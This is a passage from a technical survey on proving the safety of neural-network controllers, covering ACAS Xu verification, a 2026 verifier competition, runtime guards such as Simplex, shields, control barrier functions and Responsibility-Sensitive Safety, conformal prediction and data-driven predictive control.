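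The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one encounter, a slow drone turned as soon as the intruder came within range but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft catching up from behind when the networks turned it back into that path. In a third, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder was directly behind the drone, where the numerical value of the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause.

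The slow drone's failure may come from the system's limited range rather than from the networks. Bak and Tran did not run the lookup table through the same analysis, so it is unclear how many of the failures the compression introduced. Some encounters also involve extreme speeds, such as 1,200 feet per second (about 1,300 km/h), but the intruder in the encounter with the sudden switch flew at only 390 feet per second (about 430 km/h). The networks came from an early prototype, so later versions of ACAS Xu may not have the same faults.

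Random simulation would have missed most of this. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at constant altitude, with an average of 17 near-collisions per batch. The drone flew at 452 feet per second or less in all of these near-collisions, whereas the backward search found one at 882. When the aircraft were also changing altitude relative to each other, there were only about seven near-collisions in 150 million simulations, so at least 93 of the 100 batches had none. An earlier evaluation of the networks had used 1.5 million encounters, the size of one batch. Such evaluations compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system, so a system can do well even if it causes some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

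Bak and Tran's one proof of safety shows that, under their assumptions, the version with rounded inputs never has a near-collision if the drone flies at 1,000 feet per second or faster. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It does not apply to the original networks, which can output different commands between grid points. An aircraft maker could avoid this problem by building the rounding into the product, though this would probably reduce performance slightly.

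### What verifiers could do in 2026

The verification competition, held every year since 2020, gives a fair picture of the tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a ranking of seven tools. The July 2026 competition ranked 13. Its main track had 3,373 problems, and the winner, a branch-and-bound tool called α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the problems came from one set about classifying sentences with a very small network. α,β-CROWN solved all of those and 91% of the rest.

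| Network's task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

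These results, from α,β-CROWN, show that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The photograph classifier is by far the largest network, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The traffic-sign problems let every pixel change by 1 to 15 brightness levels out of 255, and no tool proved any of them. The winner solved only 38 of 60 problems with image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, though the organisers had deliberately included hard cases.

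Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, gave 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The winner gave one, on a set of problems whose designers had hidden counterexamples where the usual searches miss them. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none and solved 3,108 problems. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

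A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample and harder to detect. Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they can identify a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The true number of wrong answers may therefore be higher than the number they counted. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, a type of image network, while the winner managed 123. The designers of that set had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose false proofs. ACT's perfect score needs confirmation, because it gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

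One remedy is to make verifiers write out their proofs so that a smaller program can check them. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present such a checker in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* and prove that the checker is sound. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require checkable proofs eventually.

Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after each operation, so a network that narrowly meets a requirement in the verifier's calculations may violate it when it runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) finds that existing network verifiers cannot certify that the software running a network is free of faults. It provides 912 test problems, written in the programming language C, for tools that check the code itself. The largest network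 has 170,000 parameters, far fewer than the photograph classifier.

Most of the competition's problems concern a network by itself. A separate competition covers closed loops, and only four tools entered it in 2026.

### Cameras in the loop

The inputs of ACAS Xu are easy to specify because they are a few numbers with known ranges. A camera produces thousands or millions of numbers, and hardly any of the possible combinations look like a street or a runway. To prove something about a camera-based controller, a verifier needs a set that contains every image the camera could produce and few others. If the set also contains many images of visual noise, the network will probably produce an absurd output for some of them, and the proof will fail.

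The usual substitute is to take one correctly classified image and prove that the network gives the same answer even if every pixel changes slightly. For a 32 by 32 colour image in which each value may move one level up or down, such a proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 1,400 digits, but they all look the same to a person. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that a slight change in camera angle can greatly alter every pixel. Pixel ranges wide enough to cover that change would include so many other images that the resulting bounds would be useless.

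Researchers can specify the movement of the camera instead. One set of problems in the 2026 competition does this for indoor scenes, and the best tools solved 99 of its 100 problems. But the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Vibration alone would move a camera on a flying drone further than that.

For a runway or taxiway, the aircraft's position largely determines what the camera sees, so one approach is to train a second network to generate the image from the position. The competition includes a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. Its designers joined it to an image generator with four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two numbers that represent other visual variation. Instead of considering all possible images of the taxiway, the tools consider all images that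 the generator produces when these four inputs stay within their ranges. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. The proofs do not cover things the generator never draws, such as a puddle or a parked vehicle. Estornell and colleagues note that methods based on learned generators may therefore miss states that the real system can reach.

Their own method uses geometry to describe how each object in the scene moves in the image when the state changes. In one test, on a pair of linked rods, the joint angles are known only to within a range, such as 45 to 50 degrees for the first joint and 10 to 13 for the second. The method calculates the darkest and brightest value each pixel can take as the rods move through those ranges. It then puts these bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to get the next range of states. That range is guaranteed to contain every reachable state, provided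 that the scene consists of the objects described. So far the researchers have tested the method on simulated images of the rods, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart.

Nobody has a comparable description of a pedestrian. Writing a formula for all possible images of pedestrians would require solving the recognition problem that engineers use the network to solve. The competition's object-detection problems avoid this by starting from an image in which the network already finds the object. The proof then shows that the network still finds it after small changes to the pixels, and the winner proved this for 66 of 72 images. These images are only 52 pixels wide, and the proofs do not cover a pedestrian who resembles none of them.

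Engineers can still prove that the rest of the system is safe if perception meets a stated requirement, as in the 35-metre braking example.

### From a model to the world

Every proof of this kind is about a model. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes an abstract guarantee, which holds for a model, from an operational guarantee, which holds for a real machine in its surroundings. A property proved for the model also holds for the machine if every assumption about how the model corresponds to the machine and its surroundings is true. If an assumption is false, as in the braking example on wet asphalt, the guarantee holds only for the model.

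Bak and Tran's proof for fast drones depends on several such assumptions, but real intruders turn, sensors are noisy, and a drone takes time to roll into a turn. The proof also covers only encounters that begin more than 60,760 feet apart, so it does not apply to an aircraft that has just taken off nearby or that the sensors detect late. It checks for near-collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 1,200 feet per second each get 2,400 feet closer in that time, so they could pass within 500 feet of each other between checks. Bak and Tran say that slightly enlarging the sets, a known technique, would cover the time between checks.

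The same assumptions do not weaken the finding that the system is unsafe. An intruder that flies straight and a drone that follows commands perfectly are among the easier conditions the system could meet, so a failure under them is a real fault. Idealised assumptions therefore weaken a proof of safety much more than they weaken a counterexample.

To study how researchers state their assumptions, Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024. Just over half of the labels they gave the assumptions concerned the model, such as its mathematical form or accuracy. Only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception, and assumptions about the behaviour of neural networks were even rarer. Safety was the most common guarantee, but many safety guarantees held only for particular starting states.

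The researchers may still have considered their sensors. Li and colleagues sorted the assumptions by hand, and they acknowledge that they may have put some assumptions about perception in their broad modelling category. Researchers may also have left assumptions out because of page limits. But an engineer who wants to use a published guarantee needs to know what conditions the camera must meet, and the paper often omits them.

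Even a stated assumption may be hard to satisfy. Suppose a proof shows that a car stays in its lane if every estimate of its position is accurate to 20 centimetres, and tests show that 99.9% of estimates are. At ten estimates a second, the car makes 36,000 in an hour, and about 36 of them break the assumption, so the proof covers almost no complete journey. A more useful proof would tolerate brief lapses. Li and colleagues cite one whose safety guarantee allows a limited number of missing measurements in any run of a given length. For a proof like that, testers also need to measure how often errors come in clusters, which average accuracy does not show.

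For guarantees that involve chance, Li and colleagues recommend stating two probabilities: the share of journeys on which the system stays safe, and the confidence that this share is correct, since developers estimate it from limited data. For example, developers might claim with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of journeys are safe. Both numbers assume that operating conditions resemble the data, so distribution shift can invalidate them even when the mathematics is correct. A monitor can check some assumptions during operation, such as whether an intruding aircraft is still flying straight, and switch to a simpler controller if one no longer holds.

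## Can a simpler safety mechanism limit a learned controller?

Developers who cannot prove that a learned controller is safe can pair it with a simpler mechanism that limits what it does. They then need to prove only that this mechanism works and acts in time, and they can retrain the controller without repeating that proof.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. They then check that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct, whichever fast program they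 use.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list because no quick test shows whether the command is right. Sha therefore checks the state the command would lead to, and accepts even a poor command if a simple backup controller could still bring the machine to safety from that state.

### The Simplex arrangement

Sha described the Simplex design in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on machines that could do damage.

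The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still recover. Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup, braking at 8 m/s², needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, it cannot wait until 25 metres remain, because the learned controller might accelerate until the next check. Accelerating at 2 m/s², the car would cover 2 metres in that time and reach 20.2 m/s, from which the backup needs 25.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch if less than 27.5 metres remain at a check.

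The learned controller can operate only in states from which the backup can recover, so a weak backup limits a good controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that enlarges this set of states by switching among several backups to suit the situation. In path-tracking tests for a mobile robot, the design maintained safety both under injected faults and with a main controller trained to imitate demonstrations.

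In Sha's best-known example, which has no learned component, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a backup derived from the 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. While the first controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the limits that the backup can handle. Sha says engineers must verify in any such design that the complicated software cannot corrupt the backup, that the backup runs on time, and that it works despite the faults it is there to handle. A learned controller could break the second condition by using up a shared processor's time, even if it never issued a bad command.

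### Shielding

A shield removes unsafe choices before the learned controller picks one. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning in 2018.

A car drives along a road divided into cells, with a wall at the end. At each step it chooses a speed at most one cell per step faster or slower than its last, then moves that many cells. If its last speed was 2 and there are four free cells ahead, it can choose 1, 2 or 3. Choosing 3 would leave one free cell, but the lowest speed it could choose next is 2, so it would then hit the wall. The shield therefore removes 3 and lets the controller choose between 1 and 2.

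Engineers work out these removals in advance by reasoning backwards from crashes. They mark every crash as bad, then mark every state in which all the choices lead to a bad state, and repeat the second step until they find no more. Each remaining state has at least one choice that leads to another remaining state, so a car that starts in one always has a safe choice. If there are other road users, a choice counts as safe only if it avoids the bad states whatever the model allows those users to do.

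The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so shields suit small models with few choices. A controller that trains behind a shield may never learn to avoid the choices the shield blocks, so removing the shield later could be dangerous.

### Control barrier functions

Steering and braking vary continuously, and for these engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a formula h for the remaining safety margin, and the system is safe as long as h is not negative. For a car at speed v and distance d from a stopped obstacle, with guaranteed braking a, the margin is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

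h = d − v²/(2a)

Let u be the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u, so h changes at the rate −v − vu/a. The safety condition is that h must not fall faster than γh, where γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small. Rearranging the condition gives a limit on the acceleration:

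u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

At h = 0 the limit is −a, which is full braking. This table gives the limits for a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s².

| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Highest allowed u, γ = 1 per second | Highest allowed u, γ = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 m | 8 m/s² | 24 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | 8 m/s² |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² | 0 |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² | −8 m/s² |

With the larger γ, the limit takes effect later and the braking builds up more suddenly. In both cases h can shrink towards zero but never pass it, and the condition never requires more than full braking, so the car can always meet it. A program called a safety filter passes on the learned controller's command if it meets the condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. Like the simplest stopping-distance formula, this version assumes the brakes respond at once, so a real design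 has to subtract the distance the car covers during any delay.

### Flight tests

The car's formula is easy to find because full braking is plainly the best emergency action, but aircraft have no such simple formula. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) calculate the margin by simulation. Their program repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, here a level 180-degree turn, and takes the smallest margin along the predicted path as h. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, which has a weight of e^(−βh), where the constant β sets how early the backup takes effect. The pilot's control therefore falls from almost full when h is large to none when h is zero.

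In September 2024 they tested the program on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, in 14 test scenarios over five flights. The limits included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a virtual wall and a load between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot tried to break them, for example by rolling towards the wall while the program held the aircraft parallel to it. The aircraft never crossed the wall or the altitude limits.

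The measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The program had capped only the load it commanded, and the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model's. Near the floor, the aircraft also bounced gently while the pilot pushed against the limit, and the program intervened farther from it than necessary. Singletary and colleagues could reduce the bouncing by giving the backup more authority, but this would leave the pilot with less.

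A person supplied all the commands in these tests, so the tests are only indirect evidence about learned controllers. The proof assumes that the supervised controller's commands vary continuously with the aircraft's state. A ReLU network with continuous outputs meets this condition, but one that picks from a list of commands, as ACAS Xu does, can jump from a left turn to a right turn. In earlier tests, also with a human pilot, the same method stopped a quadcopter flying at over 100 km/h before it reached a virtual wall.

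### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In traffic, the obstacle ahead is usually another moving car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed rules for driving safely around other cars in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They called the rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can guarantee that nobody will hit it, so RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS is mainly a way to break safety down into conditions that engineers can check, rather than a method of driving.

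Its following-distance rule considers a bad case. The car ahead, travelling at speed w, suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking that the rule allows for. The car behind, at speed v, accelerates at a throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at b. The minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the possible acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking is 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 for the front one, the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

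If the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking within the response time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining decisions with continuous motion. The rule also fits into Simplex. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the monitor switches control to a braking backup when the gap is too short and switches it back once the gap is comfortably long enough.

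The answer depends heavily on the assumed braking. With the other values unchanged, the formula gives these distances:

| Rear car's braking | Front car's hardest braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 65.4 m |
| 2.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 18.5 m |
| 2.5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 73.5 m |

The last two rows could describe the same wet road, with the front car having poor tyres in one row and much better tyres in the other. The rear car cannot detect the difference. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because assuming harder braking by the front car covers more cases but makes the rear car drive too defensively for normal traffic.

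Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list reasons why a car may not know even its own braking ability, such as slopes, bends, overheated brakes and worn tyres. A gap long enough for an icy hill would be far too long for a dry, flat road. They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, each with its own values and proof. It would still be uncertain whether the car had picked the right set. *VLM-CASE* (2026) instead adjusts the formula continuously, limiting the assumed braking to what the road's friction allows and adding distance in poor visibility. It relies on a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, to assess the conditions, so a mistake by a learned component could make the guard's required distance too short.

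Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula misses. The formula compares the positions where the two cars stop, but a rear car with better brakes can hit the front one before either has stopped. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², the front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car holds its speed for the half-second response time. The formula gives a minimum distance of 21.3 metres, but the rear car gains 23.5 metres on the front one before their speeds match. The original proof is valid because it assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes, but a car that applies the formula where this assumption doesn't hold can crash. Koopman and colleagues added a second check for such cases.

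### A lidar guard for a simulated car

RSS cannot keep a safe distance from a car that the perception system has missed, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* points out. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the guard its own obstacle detector, which groups lidar points by geometry, without a neural network. Earlier work proved that this method detects any obstacle above a minimum height that increases with distance. Engineers can use this result to calculate the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time.

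They tested the guard in CARLA, a driving simulator, with an end-to-end driving network called TransFuser++. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each version of the system ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in the next lane.

| | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: runs completed |
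|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Network with guard | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Network with guard that uses lane markings | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The plain guard braked for almost anything nearby, so it usually stopped the car for an obstacle that was not in its way. The improved version uses lane markings from the network to brake fully for obstacles in the car's own lane but only release the throttle for those in the next lane. Successful runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone.

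Safety standards normally forbid a guard from using unverified information from a learned component, but the guard designed by Bansal and colleagues uses lane markings detected by a neural network. They prove that it still protects against missed obstacles if the lane markings are detected correctly, and they argue that a car that detects them wrongly is in danger anyway. But if the network gets both the lane markings and the obstacles wrong, the guard may let the car coast towards an obstacle that a guard that ignores lane markings would have braked for. They treat lane and obstacle detection as independent, yet both outputs come from the same network, so an unfamiliar scene could plausibly make both wrong.

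Ten runs without a collision are weak statistical evidence, because the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in four runs. The case for the guard therefore rests mainly on its proof, which assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or vehicles moving away, as on a divided highway. The proof does not cover a pedestrian who crosses the road.

### Safety nets

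Neural networks that compress a lookup table, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance, can have a safety net, a store of the correct answers for the table entries they get wrong. A program checks this store first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center measured the overhead of this approach in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They used HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance.

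| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries, all networks together | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Both systems would fit on a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory, whereas the researchers estimate that the full lookup table would need 4 GiB or more. Each answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop processor, and the aircraft needs only one per second. The VCAS networks get 2.23% of entries wrong, which requires about 800,000 stored corrections, and these take up almost all of the memory the system uses. A worse network would need more corrections, but the combined system would be just as correct.

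The guarantee covers only the table's entries. HCAS has 41 values for the direction to the other aircraft, about one every nine degrees, and the system rounds anything in between to the nearest entry. The original tables interpolate between entries, so their advice there can differ from the system's. The researchers did no flight tests, and they tested much smaller problems than the real ones. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, and a full ACAS Xu table would have roughly 10,000 times as many entries for each network.

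### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Developers who have no table of right answers can still check whether a network's input resembles its training data. One type of monitor compares the values the network computes internally for a new image with those for the training images and raises an alarm if they are far apart. Another runs several separately trained networks and raises an alarm when they disagree. After an alarm, the car can slow down or move to its fallback state.

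Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report "unknown" or "degraded" so that the planner does not treat a guess as a fact. But a network does not necessarily get an unfamiliar input wrong. It may recognise a pedestrian in an odd costume and miss one in ordinary clothes. Several networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

Setting the alarm threshold is also difficult. At ten images a second, a monitor that raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal images does so 36 times an hour. Requiring five flagged images in a row will make false alarms much rarer, but it delays the alarm by almost half a second, in which a car at 20 m/s travels up to 10 metres. Bansal and colleagues note that methods for estimating a network's uncertainty can flag doubtful outputs but give no firm guarantee.

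### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee. It uses a network's past errors to set a margin around its next output. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead. Developers take 999 examples that they did not use in training, compare each estimate with the true distance, and sort the errors by size. If the 990th smallest error is 3 metres, they put a margin of 3 metres around every new estimate.

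If the new example comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls in the first 990 is at least 99%. This holds however accurate the network is, though a less accurate network gets a wider margin. In general, with n examples and a permitted miss rate α, developers set the margin to the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A guard can subtract this margin from the network's estimate before calculating h. If the estimate is 40 metres and the margin is 3, the guard uses 37.

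The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the old and new examples are equally likely in any order. Distribution shift breaks this condition. If developers collect their examples in summer, the 99% may not hold in snow. A new controller can also break the condition by driving the car into situations that the old one avoided.

Coverage is also an average over all conditions. If the margin contains the true distance in every daytime image and in 90% of night-time images, and a tenth of the images are taken at night, overall coverage is 99%. Zheng and colleagues mention bounds that vary with the state of the system, which can reduce this problem. The method also needs at least 999,999 examples to deliver a miss rate of one in a million. A margin around a distance does not help if the network fails to detect the car.

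### When the guard shares the blind spot

Critics of these designs argue that a guard can fail when its information is wrong or incomplete. A barrier function calculated from the network's list of objects will not stop the car from hitting something missing from that list. A separate sensor and a simpler detection method make a shared failure less likely, as in the simulated lidar tests, but heavy rain can still impair a camera and a lidar together. Amazon's delivery drones crashed after false lidar readings in rain, and a guard that relied on the same lidar would have made the same mistake.

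A guard also stops only the dangers that its formula describes. For example, the Waymo cars that passed school buses in Austin and Atlanta would not have violated a following-distance rule by doing so. Engineers can write a rule for school buses, but the guard would then rely on learned perception to recognise them.

### When there is nowhere safe to stop

Many guards for cars end by braking to a stop, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in a freeway lane is itself in danger. Mathematically, a guard needs only a set of safe states that the backup can reach and then stay in, such as level flight away from a boundary. Singletary and colleagues' turn serves this purpose, but only if the surrounding air is clear. They leave collision avoidance with nearby aircraft for later work.

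Sometimes the vehicle cannot reach any such set. Koopman and colleagues point out that a car on a steep icy hill may slide whatever its brakes do. The guard then has to act before the car reaches the hill, so it must forecast the road as well as measure the gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime filters check for local dangers such as collisions, but not whether the vehicle can still finish its task with the resources it has left. A drone that takes detours to avoid every obstacle could run out of battery over a crowd.

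### The cost of caution

A guard that intervenes too often makes the learned controller pointless. The plain lidar guard nearly did this, letting the car finish only one run in ten. The 40.4-metre RSS gap is also restrictive because it reduces traffic flow. At 20 m/s, a lane of 5-metre cars carries about 1,600 cars an hour with this gap, compared with about 4,000 with the 12.8-metre gap. Other drivers will also move into a 40-metre gap, and the car then has to brake to restore it. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that RSS can require more distance than a car needs to avoid a collision.

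Needless braking can also cause a crash. Suppose two cars with equally good brakes are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, and a guard in the front car brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that is not there. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the rear car covers 30 metres before it starts braking and hits the front car. Under RSS, the driver behind would be responsible, even though the guard's braking triggered the crash. Jäger and colleagues mention chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth between commands, as a weakness of safety filters.

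Designers can make a guard less disruptive by having it report an obstacle to the planner and request a new path before braking. When Bansal and colleagues tried this in a second simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, usually because it had begun to change lanes early enough. In the other ten runs, the new path came too late or not at all, and the guard still had to stop the car.

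## Can a controller designed from measurements have guaranteed stability?

For some plants, engineers can design a controller from recorded measurements and prove that it keeps the plant stable. This proof covers the controller itself, whereas a safety guard only limits what a learned controller can do. A plant is stable if, after a small push, it stays near its target and eventually returns to it. A drone with a target height of 10 metres is not stable if it keeps swinging above and below that height without settling.

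Stability is a minimum requirement. A stable car can still cross into the next lane before returning to the lane centre after a gust, so limits such as lane edges need their own proof or a guard. To prove stability, engineers usually look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step until the controlled system reaches its target.

### Two readings and a controller

Suppose a plant has one input u and one state x, which is its distance from the target. It obeys x(next) = ax + bu, but a and b are unknown. An engineer starts it at x = 1 with u = 0 and measures x = 1.2 one step later, so a = 1.2. The engineer then applies u = −1 and measures x = 0.44. Since 1.2 × 1.2 − b = 0.44, b = 1.

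Without control, this plant moves 20% farther from its target at every step. With the controller u = −kx, the next state is (1.2 − k)x, which is closer to zero if 1.2 − k lies between −1 and 1. Any k between 0.2 and 2.2 therefore makes the plant stable, with x² as the Lyapunov function. Within this range, the plant reaches its target in one step with k = 1.2, but with k = 2.1 it overshoots every time and takes 22 steps to lose 90% of its deviation.

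This is the indirect route from data to a controller, in which the engineer fits a model and then designs the controller for that model. The direct route uses the measurements without fitting a model. For example, to predict what happens from x = 1 with u = −1, the engineer can subtract 0.2 times the first reading from the second. The starting state is then 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 and the input is −1, as required, so the predicted result is 0.44 − 0.24 = 0.2. This is correct, and the engineer didn't need values for a or b to calculate it.

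### The fundamental lemma

In 2005, Jan Willems and colleagues proved when weighted sums of recorded data are enough to describe a system's behavior. Their result, now known as the fundamental lemma, applies to linear systems whose equations do not change over time. The system must also be controllable, which means that suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other. If the inputs in one recording were varied enough, a sequence of L inputs and outputs is possible for the system if and only if it is a weighted sum of the overlapping L-step windows of that recording.

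For the lemma, an input signal is varied enough if it is persistently exciting of order L + n, where n is the number of state variables. A signal is persistently exciting of order d if no fixed linear relation links the d values in every window of d consecutive inputs. A constant signal fails at order 2, because the second value always equals the first. A single sine wave fails at order 3, because each value is a fixed linear combination of the two before it. For one input, a recording of order d needs at least 2d − 1 steps, according to *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019). *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021) later showed that some systems need less variation and that the lemma extends to some uncontrollable systems.

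Data from normal operation can easily fail the test. If the example plant already runs with u = −0.7x, its state halves at every step. Those readings fit both a = 1.2 with b = 1 and a = 0.5 with b = 0, where the input has no effect. Engineers can add random inputs while they record, though that may be unacceptable in a car with passengers. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, note that several short recordings can together provide the same variation as one long recording.

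### Predictive control from recorded data

Data-enabled predictive control, which Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler introduced in 2019, uses the lemma in place of a model. At each step, the controller finds weights for the recorded windows so that the weighted sum of their early parts matches the last few inputs and outputs. The same weighted sum of their later parts gives a plan for the coming inputs and a prediction of the outputs. Many sets of weights fit, each giving a different plan, and the controller picks the plan predicted to keep the plant closest to its target within the permitted limits. It applies the first input of the plan, measures again and repeats the calculation.

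With exact data from a linear system, data-driven predictive control gives the same commands as predictive control with a perfect model (Berberich and Allgöwer, 2024, *An Overview of Systems-Theoretic Guarantees in Data-Driven Model Predictive Control*). Neither is automatically stable, and a controller that plans too few steps ahead can destabilise a plant that was stable without it. The stability proofs therefore require either a long enough plan or a plan that stays at the target for its last n steps. The second condition is simple, but the controller then works only from states that can reach the target within the planned time.

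Real measurements contain noise, so usually no sensible weights fit them exactly. Designers allow a small mismatch and penalise it. They also penalise large weights, because a weight of 50 on a noisy recording multiplies its noise by 50 too. For noise of at most ε, Berberich and Allgöwer give a guarantee of this form, where x is the deviation from the target:

|x after t steps|² ≤ cᵗ · |x at the start|² + β(ε)

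The constant c is less than 1, so the first term decays to zero, but the second remains whenever there is noise. The plant therefore returns to a region around its target, and this region grows with the noise. The proof requires that the noise be small enough and that the designers know an upper limit on the number of state variables. The designers must also tune the penalties. In *Autonomous path following using data-driven predictive control* (2026), the controller followed a double lane change at several speeds, but its performance depended strongly on the tuning.

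### One controller for every system that fits

Suppose a disturbance, such as a gust, may have shifted the example plant by up to 0.1 at each step. The first reading then implies that a is between 1.1 and 1.3. For each a, the second implies that b is between 1.2a − 0.54 and 1.2a − 0.34. The engineer cannot tell which of these plants is the real one, so a single k has to work for all of them.

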